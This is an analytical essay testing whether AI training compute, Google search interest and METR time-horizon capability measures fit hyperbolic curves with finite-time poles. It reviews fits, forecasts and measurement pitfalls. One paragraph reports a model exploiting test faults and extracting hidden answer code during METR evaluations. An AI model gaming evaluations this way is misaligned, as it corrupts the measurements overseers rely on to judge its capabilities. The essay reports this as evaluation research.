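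Hyperbolas with q = 3 and the same starting rates reach their poles in December 2021 and at the end of 2022, before GPT-4 appeared. A gentler hyperbola, with q = 10 and the slower starting rate, predicts 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, very close to the estimate. But it also predicts that compute will have grown about a million-fold between GPT-3 and November 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that the top-five trend has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

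### The current rate and the time left to a pole

In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave the doubling time as 5.2 months, which is fivefold growth a year. Its earlier 90 per cent interval for this trend was fourfold to sixfold.

If the next doubling takes 5.2 months, a hyperbola with q = 1 reaches its pole in 10.4 months, in September 2027. With q = 3, the pole is about 25 months away, in December 2028. Both dates are in the future, so the lack of a singularity so far doesn't rule them out. But both hyperbolas also imply much slower growth in the past. Over the previous six years, compute would have grown only about eightfold with q = 1 and 57-fold with q = 3, far short of 10,000-fold.

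A hyperbola with q = 100 comes close, with growth of about 9,300-fold, but its pole is more than sixty years away, so over six years it is nearly exponential. The steady rate since 2020 is therefore strong evidence against any hyperbola with a pole in the next few years, but very little evidence against one with a pole late in the century.

### Gaps in the recent data

The newest figures are less certain than the older ones. In July 2026, about a year after the release of xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about fourfold a year. If the fivefold trend had continued for another year, the largest run would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company may have trained such a model without disclosing it, or Grok 4 may still be the largest. It is unclear which, because few developers of closed models release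 enough detail for a good estimate.

The best models also aren't always the ones with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone to continue the pattern. (Pretraining is the long first phase, when a model learns from a huge body of text.)

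OpenAI instead put more effort into post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to reason through problems, among other skills. Until late 2024, post-training typically took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that new methods let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Threefold growth over that period is a doubling every 19 months, close to the pace before 2010. The compute trend for the best models is therefore very different from the trend for the largest training runs.

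Post-training could also temporarily speed up the growth of training compute. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and total compute would suddenly grow much faster. Epoch AI expects the tenfold pace to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon make up most of the compute budget.

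Analysts also have to choose what to count as training compute. These figures cover the final run but not experiments, so GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. If a large model generates training data for a small one, analysts have to decide whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

### Chips, power and money

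Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The doubling time rose from less than five months to nine months.

Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply if each run lasts longer or takes a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models grow 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Runs longer than that are probably uneconomic. A rising share of the chips can't sustain faster growth indefinitely either, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out. Once training time stops growing, compute can grow fivefold a year while the chip supply grows 2.5-fold only if the largest run's share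 of the chips doubles every year. Starting from 3 per cent of the world's AI chips, the largest run would need all of them after about five years.

Training also competes for compute with running finished models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, so they had room to expand. But it also lists evidence that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

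Power and construction are slower to change. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more slowly than training compute. The current record-holder, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

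The cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth, almost exactly the observed rate for training compute. If spending growth slowed to twofold a year and chips kept improving at the same pace, compute would grow threefold a year and its doubling time would lengthen to 7.6 months.

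## Google Trends and search interest in AI

Search interest is the least suitable of the three series for finding a pole, the date at which a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity. Google Trends measures interest in a term as a share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100, so its values can't go to infinity. The published figures for AI show a large jump after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but they show little about the shape of the curve since then.

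### How Google calculates the index

According to Google's documentation, the tool takes a sample of searches and divides those for a given term by all searches in the same place and period. It then scales the results so that the highest value in the chosen window is 100:

index = 100 × s/s_max, where s = n/N

Here n is the number of searches for the term, N is the total number of searches, s is the term's share, and s_max is the highest share in the window. Google leaves out repeated searches by the same person within a short time and adds a little random noise to protect privacy.

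The growth rate of the index is therefore the growth rate of n minus that of N. The index can fall even while the number of searches rises, as Google News Initiative's lesson for journalists, *Google Trends*, points out. If searches about AI grew by 10 per cent in a year and all searches by 15 per cent, the index for AI would fall by about 4 per cent. This matters now because total searches are growing quickly. *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google queries were growing faster than at any time in five years.

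Google draws a new sample every day, so the same request returns slightly different numbers on different days. In a peer-reviewed tutorial, *Google search data for psychological scientists*, Moon and Barlev (2026) downloaded the same series on six days and measured how well the copies agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. Series without zeros averaged 0.95, those with up to 10 per cent zeros averaged 0.73, and those with more than half zeros averaged only 0.06, which makes them useless. A zero means that the number of searches fell below an undisclosed privacy threshold, not that nobody searched. People now search for "AI" often enough that sampling matters little, but data for rare phrases and early years are less reliable. Moon and Barlev suggest 2011 as a starting point.

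Google has also changed how it assigns searches to places, in 2011, and how it collects data, in 2016, 2017 and 2022, to improve both. The 2022 change came in the same year as ChatGPT, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a separate Google service for health researchers, values for 2022 were generally higher after the change than before it. To avoid counting changes in method as growth, an analyst can include a one-off step in the fit at each of these dates.

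Early Google users were also unusually interested in science and technology, so the share of searches on these subjects could fall as more people came online, even if nobody lost interest. For AI, this would lower measured growth in the early years and make later growth look like an acceleration.

### Search terms and topics

Google Trends users can look up a search term or a topic. Google's *Compare Trends search terms* explains that a term matches only searches containing those words, without synonyms, misspellings or plurals, so "artificial intelligence" doesn't count searches for just "AI". A topic groups searches for the same concept in any language, and Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* describes topics as generally more reliable than search terms.

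Moon and Barlev are more sceptical, because Google doesn't publish which searches a topic includes. When they checked, the weather topic seemed to leave out the Spanish words for weather. The topic for lions spiked in July 2011, when Apple released an operating system called Lion. The topic for psychological stress dipped worldwide around the end of 2016 and recovered towards the end of 2018, but searches for "stress" and "stressed" didn't follow the same pattern. A similar recovery in an AI topic would look like accelerating interest.

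The term "AI" also matches searches that aren't about artificial intelligence. *Google Trends Data*, the method note for the OECD's charts of AI searches, gives Adobe Illustrator as an example of a related topic that the OECD had to remove.

The terms people search for can also change. In September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The following month, *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported that US searches for the new phrase had tripled while interest in "AI" was falling. The old phrase was still ahead in all 50 states in November, according to a CNN analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026). Anyone who tracks a single phrase could mistake a change of name for a loss of interest. Joining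 several terms with a plus sign in Trends reduces this problem.

### What scaling and rounding do to a fit

Rescaling alone multiplies every value by the same constant, which changes the height of a curve but not its growth rate, doubling time, power q or pole date.

Rounding causes much larger errors. Google rounds the index to whole numbers, so a move from 1 to 2 is almost meaningless. In an example from Moon and Barlev, the true value could have risen by 14 per cent, from 1.4 to 1.6, or fourfold, from 0.6 to 2.4. If the two values are a year apart, the doubling time is more than five years in the first case and six months in the second.

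Rounding can create a false acceleration. Suppose the true index starts at 0.6 and grows by a steady 30 per cent a year. Google would show 1 for the first four years and 2 in the fifth, so the series would appear flat for three years and then double in one. The error is much smaller at higher values. A reported rise from 10 to 20 means true growth of between 86 and 116 per cent, so it makes sense to leave out values below about 10.

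Zeros need similar care because they have no logarithm. Almost nobody searched for "ChatGPT" before the product existed, and replacing the zeros with a small number would give an enormous growth rate at launch that depends on the number chosen. The Poisson rule doesn't apply to the index because it isn't a count, but downloading the series on several days gives a direct estimate of the sampling error.

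#### When a new peak arrives

When searches for a term reach a new peak, Google Trends rescales every earlier value. Suppose interest rises from 8 to a peak of 100, and a later peak is five times higher. On the new chart, the old peak is 20 and the starting value is 1.6, which Google rounds to 2. The rounding makes the first rise look tenfold instead of 12.5-fold. The early years also look flatter on a linear scale, which makes the recent rise seem more sudden.

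Downloads with different peaks have to be rescaled before they can be joined. To get weekly data for 13 years, Moon and Barlev downloaded three five-year series, each sharing a year with the next, and used the shared years to calculate the scaling ratios. The ratios are less reliable when the shared values are small, because Google Trends rounds to whole numbers. If a week has the value 80 in the older download and 4 in the newer one, the true ratio is anywhere from about 18 to 23. An error in the ratio creates a false jump where the series meet. Using a whole year of overlap and giving more weight to the larger values reduces this error.

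In July 2025, Google (2025) announced a Trends API that lets programs request the data directly. Its scaling stays the same from one request to the next, so analysts should be able to add new months without downloading the old ones again. The values still measure relative interest, not the number of searches. Access is limited, since Google describes the API as an alpha test and asks users to apply.

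The API covers only the last 1,800 days. A request at the end of November 2026 goes back to late December 2021, so it includes only eleven months of data from before ChatGPT's release. The release will drop out of the window by about November 2027, so it is worth saving the data before then for any later test of this period.

### The ceiling on a share

No term can account for more than 100 per cent of searches, so a hyperbola can describe only part of its history. A simple case shows when the limit would start to matter. Suppose the number of AI searches follows a hyperbola with q = 1 and the number of all other searches stays constant. The share of AI searches is then

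s = a/(a + t_s − t)

where a is a constant. This is also a hyperbola, but it reaches 100 per cent at t_s, when the number of searches becomes infinite, and its own pole would come slightly later, at t_s + a.

If the share is 0.1 per cent five years before t_s, then a is less than two days. The share reaches 1 per cent about six months before t_s and 10 per cent 16 days before. The ceiling would barely affect the curve until the last few weeks, so years of data could fit a hyperbola well even though the share can never become infinite.

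AI's share of Google searches would level off long before it reached 100 per cent, because people will go on searching for football scores and the weather. A logistic curve, with a ceiling that may be far below 100 per cent, is therefore a natural alternative to an exponential or hyperbolic one. The public index doesn't show how close the share is to that ceiling, because a value of 100 marks only the highest share so far. An older Google service gives approved researchers the share itself, multiplied by ten million, but they may not pass the data on, so a published fit is hard to check.

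### AI searches from 2022 to 2026

Anyone can download the index, but the published figures below are snapshots of different terms in different countries, so they don't form one series. The earliest are from *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts. Later figures come from a survey of Indian searches (described by Bhardwaj in *India searches shift to AI, work-life balance, culture*), an analysis of US searches (Canback, *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, 2026), and Google's South African data (The Citizen, *Google Search no longer passive*, 2026).

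| Date | Place | Searches | Level or change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | World | AI | About three times the level of less than a year earlier | Stewart |
| February 2023 | US | OpenAI | Up about 15-fold since ChatGPT's release | Stewart |
| February 2023 | US | "ChatGPT" | Ahead of "Taylor Swift", but a third of "Wordle" | Stewart |
| 2025 | India | Using AI tools | 235 million a month, up 154 per cent in a year | Bhardwaj |
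| March 2026 | US | Leading AI terms | Behind only YouTube and football among the terms compared | Canback |
| Spring 2026 | South Africa | "prompt" | Up 1,200 per cent in a year | The Citizen |
| October 2026 | US | "AI" | Falling | Cawley |

Only the Indian figure is in absolute numbers. It implies a doubling time of about nine months, but a single growth rate can't show whether that rate is rising.

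The largest percentage increases are the least representative, because reports on search trends pick out the terms that rose most, and these often start from almost nothing. The OECD warns in its note that rising topics with very high growth may have had few earlier searches, if any. A curve fitted to searches for a term chosen for its recent surge will almost always look explosive.

### Steady growth or jumps

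The early figures look like a jump. According to Stewart, for most of the previous decade people worldwide searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. Searches for AI then tripled in less than a year, matching searches for birds. Stewart thought ChatGPT's popularity was driving the interest in AI and OpenAI, but he did no statistical analysis and left open whether interest would grow, level off or fall.

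US searches for OpenAI could not have kept growing at the same pace. They grew 15-fold in 85 days, doubling about every three weeks, and another year at that rate would have multiplied them by more than 100,000. By Stewart's estimate, they were already about as common as searches for Samsung. If even one US search in 100,000 was for Samsung, searches for OpenAI would have had to exceed the total number of US Google searches.

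The worldwide figure is harder to judge. If searches for AI had continued to triple every year, they would have been about 60 times as common in November 2026 as in February 2023. A worldwide chart that peaks in November 2026 would then show a value of about 2 out of 100 for February 2023. A value of 30 or 40 would mean that growth had been far slower.

Canback's comparison suggests that US interest did not collapse after the first wave, since AI terms ranked above "iPhone", which he calls the previous leader. But a rank doesn't show how fast interest grew, and his US search terms aren't comparable with Stewart's worldwide topic. Cawley reports that interest fell, which is evidence against continuous acceleration in the US, although the change of name or faster growth in other searches could explain some of the fall.

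A sudden jump in search interest can be mistaken for hyperbolic growth. Suppose the index averages 10 for three years, jumps to 30 in the fourth and stays there. After four years, a hyperbola with q = 1, a free baseline and a pole five weeks after the last data point fits with an R² of 0.997. The fit would predict a singularity just as interest stopped growing, and the index would still be 30 after the pole had passed.

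A fairer test includes the jump among the candidates:

log(index) = a + g·t + b·E

where E is 0 before an event and 1 after it. The coefficient b measures the size of the jump, and g measures the growth that remains once the fit has allowed for it. If g is close to zero, the path is a step between two plateaus. If g is clearly positive and constant, interest grew exponentially apart from the jump. A hyperbola should have to beat this model on BIC and on later data, not just a smooth exponential.

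The analyst should choose the events before looking at the curve. ChatGPT's release is an obvious choice, but with enough product launches, it's easy to find one near any bend. Some jumps also fade, so the model needs another term for the decline. For example, searches for the word game Wordle had fallen to about a third of their spring 2022 level by February 2023.

None of the comparisons in the table fits a curve to the index or tests for a pole. Pedersen's five series don't include search data, which would be a natural way to test his claim that human attention is accelerating.

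### Why people search for AI

People may search for AI out of curiosity, worry or practical need. Many who type "ChatGPT" into Google probably just want to open the website. These searches rise as the product gains users and fall if those users switch to an app or a bookmark, even when the model stays the same. South African searches for AI detection rose 160 per cent in one month to a record in March 2026, which The Citizen links to worry about academic integrity.

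Searches made for these reasons don't measure what AI systems can do. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, worked well at first but became less accurate, partly because news coverage led healthy people to look up symptoms. Moon and Barlev recommend keeping conclusions as close as possible to the searches themselves. Searches for AI are reasonable evidence that people are thinking about AI, but news of a model can increase them even if the model is not much better than the last one.

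Chatbots may also reduce the number of searches, because people can ask a chatbot about AI instead. Google is adding chatbot-style search to its own search engine through AI Mode, which accounted for 6.8 per cent of searches in October data from the analytics firm Similarweb, according to Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. Google excludes from Trends the internal searches AI Mode makes while preparing an answer, but its documentation doesn't explain how Trends treats the questions people type into AI Mode. If those questions count towards total searches, longer conversations about cooking or travel would lower the index for AI even as more people used AI.

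## What the same test shows on measures of AI capability

Papers, training compute and searches measure how much effort and attention people give to AI. The claim of a coming singularity is about AI systems themselves, which may improve faster or slower than the effort behind them. Measures of capability show clearer signs of recent acceleration than the paper counts do. But curves that never reach infinity at a finite date fit these measures about as well as hyperbolas, which do, and the earliest such dates predicted by the fitted hyperbolas have already passed.

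### Two measures of capability

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and then runs each AI model on the same tasks several times. It assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer:

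p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which that chance is 50 per cent. Unlike an exam score, h has no upper limit, so it could follow a hyperbola.

Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, according to METR's notes on the measure's limitations (2026), so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job.

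The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. By that rule, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in that length.

### A shorter doubling time since 2024

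*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, but the exponential fit much better than either.

METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 in its January 2026 revision. The table gives the doubling times before and after the change.

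| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

In both columns, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, which is a sign of acceleration. But the revision alone shortened the doubling time since 2024 by about a fifth. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, although the models themselves had not changed.

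A straight line through the longest and shortest doubling times in the right-hand column, each plotted at the middle of its period, falls to about three weeks by the middle of 2026 and reaches zero around the end of that year.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, far longer than three weeks and no shorter than the January figure. The two estimates come from different tasks, so they don't prove that growth slowed, but they give no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

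The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

### The hyperbola of August 2025

The best-documented attempt to find a pole in AI capability is *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. A user called Valentin2026 posted it on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, after METR published its estimate for GPT-5. The idea came from condensed matter physics, where some quantities go to infinity as a power of the distance to a critical point. Valentin2026 expected a measure of technological progress to do the same before a singularity.

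With q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and higher values of q improved the fit further. Valentin2026 capped q at 3 because critical exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and because of a suggestion that a model able to do month-long tasks reliably could do any cognitive task. That would put the pole at most a few months after the one-month mark. The resulting pole dates were 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3.

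Another user, gjm, read the code and found the mismatch described earlier. The post had fitted the hyperbola to raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared errors on the raw scale, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. When gjm fitted both curves to raw values, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Both curves have two free parameters once q is fixed, so this comparison needs no penalty for extra parameters. Valentin2026 checked the code, agreed and added a correction to the top of the post.

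The fit in the original results kept improving as q rose, which was another warning sign. Hyperbolas with a high q are nearly exponential, so this is what we would expect from exponential data. Capping q at 3 kept the pole close but ruled out the curves most like an exponential.

#### How the forecasts turned out

A better fit to old data doesn't guarantee a better forecast, but we can now compare three of these curves with later measurements because the dates of their poles have passed. For each curve, the post gives the time between the horizon reaching one month and the pole. We use this to calculate the curve's height, taking a month as 167 working hours, and all the curves then agree with METR's original figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. For the exponential, we use the one gjm published, which doubles every 4.5 months.

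| Curve fitted in August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.9 hours | 5.6 hours | 16 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | Pole passed | Pole passed | Pole passed |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6.4 hours | 21 hours | Pole passed |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 5.0 hours | 10 hours | 580 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 5 | 4.4 hours | 7.4 hours | 48 hours |
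| Measured | 4.8 hours | 12 hours | About 40 hours |

The hyperbola with q = 3 did well until February 2026, and better than the exponential. By September it predicted that Astra could handle tasks of more than three months, about 15 times the reported length of one work week. Its pole came five days before METR published an update in which the horizon was still finite.

The exponential was too low each time, by a factor of about 2.5 for Astra. The hyperbola with q = 5, which Valentin2026 had excluded, comes closest for Astra, and the date of its pole, December 2027, has not yet arrived. This is weak evidence for a pole, because METR changed its tasks between the fit and the later measurements. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon to 3.6 hours. From there to Astra's 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, so an exponential only slightly faster than gjm's would also match.

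Growth within 2026 isn't clear evidence for the q = 5 curve either. The curve predicts a 6.5-fold rise between Opus 4.6 and Astra, but the measured rise was about 3.3-fold, a doubling every four months. June 2027 will provide a better test. By then, the hyperbola implies a horizon of about 3,900 hours, nearly two years of work, while an exponential that doubles every 3.7 months from Astra's level implies about 210 hours.

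### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI made a broader comparison using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI ranked the curves with the out-of-sample test described earlier, mainly by their average error over the six months after each fitting period.

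With so few models, one unusual release could change the ranking of the curves. Epoch AI therefore repeated the comparison with some observations left out, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as including only record-setting models or all the main releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

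Three of the four measures accelerated. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across them. These lines show a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On METR's time horizon, this means exponential growth at one rate, then a jump, then exponential growth at a faster rate. Several steepening curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape.

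WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line described it best. One possible reason is that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Another is that the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

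#### A hyperbola in the logarithm

Epoch AI's hyperbola also makes a stronger claim than Valentin2026's. It describes the logarithm of the horizon H:

log H = a + b/(t_s − t)

For an ordinary hyperbola in H, log H depends only on the logarithm of (t_s − t), as shown earlier, so H grows far more slowly towards the pole than it does on Epoch AI's curve. If b and q are both 1 and time is in years, the ordinary hyperbola grows tenfold between one year and a tenth of a year before the pole, while Epoch AI's curve grows about 8,000-fold.

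Epoch AI's results don't directly test Valentin2026's curve, because none of the eight candidates is an ordinary hyperbola in H. A quadratic in log H resembles one while the pole is still far away, but it has no pole. The same caution applies to the ECI, where a straight line already corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

### A sigmoid fitted to the same horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a levelling-off equally well. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which yearly gains shrink, was 6 June 2025.

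The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison has the same problem as the one in Valentin2026's post. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to raw horizons, whereas METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms, and Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the raw scale. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

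Later models do not fit the simple sigmoid. Its ceiling is twice the level at its inflection point, which was supposedly in mid-2025. The best models at that time had horizons of one and a half to two hours in METR's original data, so the ceiling must be roughly three to four hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours eight months after the supposed inflection.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss, which multiplies two sigmoids, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids can keep growing steeply until the last one levels off, because a new technology takes over as an older one stops improving. In their fit, basic abilities pass their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning passes its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens,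 unless there is another breakthrough. The November update doesn't show this flattening, but it came only a few months after the predicted turn.

The conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says the goal is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

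*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, comes closer to a neutral comparison. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, instead of first calculating horizons and then fitting a trend to them. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The four shapes' scores for predicting left-out data were too close to show which was best, but their forecasts differed widely.

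| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average dates, and their uncertainty ranges are wide. In the straight-line version, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent range of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

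The reanalysis also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity, or pole, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, here a range of pole dates that seem plausible before looking at the data, and then uses the data to narrow or shift that range. The range hardly changed, so any pole date from the model would have come from the analyst's initial assumption. The data neither support nor exclude a pole within the range considered.

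These results cover models tested on the revised set of tasks. A member of METR's staff replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When the author added the older models, the four shapes still fit about equally well, although a bend in the data made any single smooth curve less convincing. The reanalysis didn't test a line with a break, which did best in Epoch AI's study.

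### Why the top of the scale is hard to measure

A hyperbola and an exponential differ most at the top of the scale, where METR's measurements are weakest, which makes it harder for more data to settle which curve fits better. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR had already described those tasks as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), meaning that the best models could do almost all of them.

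Suppose one model has a horizon, h, of 100 hours and another has one of 1,000 hours, but the longest task takes 30 hours. Both models succeed on most tasks, so estimating h requires extending the success curve beyond the data, and small errors in the curve's slope, β, cause large errors in h. Even a real pole would be undetectable with these tasks, because the scores would approach 100 per cent.

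Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive the results had become by March 2026. Its official horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. In METR's analysis of modelling assumptions (2026), excluding tasks with published solutions reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success reduced it to about nine hours, even though this raised the model's success rate. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved its 50 per cent point to longer tasks.

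The test for a pole is affected by whether the February figure is 7 or 12 hours. Growth from 12 hours to Astra's 40 hours is a doubling every four months, which suggests steady or slowing growth since GPT-5. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes instead gives a doubling every 2.8 months, which would fit a hyperbola.

Long tasks are also hard to time. In January, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which would exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models and make growth appear to accelerate.

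The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling the times humans took on the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could still raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, in which case their shorter times could distort the doubling time too.

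Cheating also complicates the measurements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

The longer tasks in the November update allow the series to measure more capable models, but they also change what it measures. To separate growth from the effect of the new tasks, an analyst also needs older models' results on those tasks, preferably for several models from each year.

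### Figures from inside the companies

Developers' internal figures can include unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks most of the current acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

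Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published scores also allow another reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) matched them quite well with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. On either reading, the scores show one change of pace, as in Epoch AI's study, not the continuing acceleration of a hyperbola.

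Models do much worse on the real research work in OpenAI's figures than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents completed about half of the tasks lasting a few hours, while METR's horizon was about a week.

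A shorter horizon doesn't necessarily mean slower growth. In METR's formula, doubling a task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by a fixed amount. With OpenAI's figures, the formula implies that the task length for a given success rate doubled every 2.5 to 4.6 months over a seven-month period. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is within that range.

Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion from the same company's data. After adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, he estimates that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80 per cent of the time. He finds that this task length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both results can be true because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, so agents could have improved quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

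## What a pole date would require, and how earlier ones fared

A fitted pole date is credible only if something will keep raising the growth rate until then. In practice, this requires feedback in which a higher level causes faster percentage growth. World population had such feedback for centuries, and its best-known pole date, 13 November 2026, has now passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The feedback had stopped decades earlier, while population was still above the fitted curve.

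### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted a hyperbola by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

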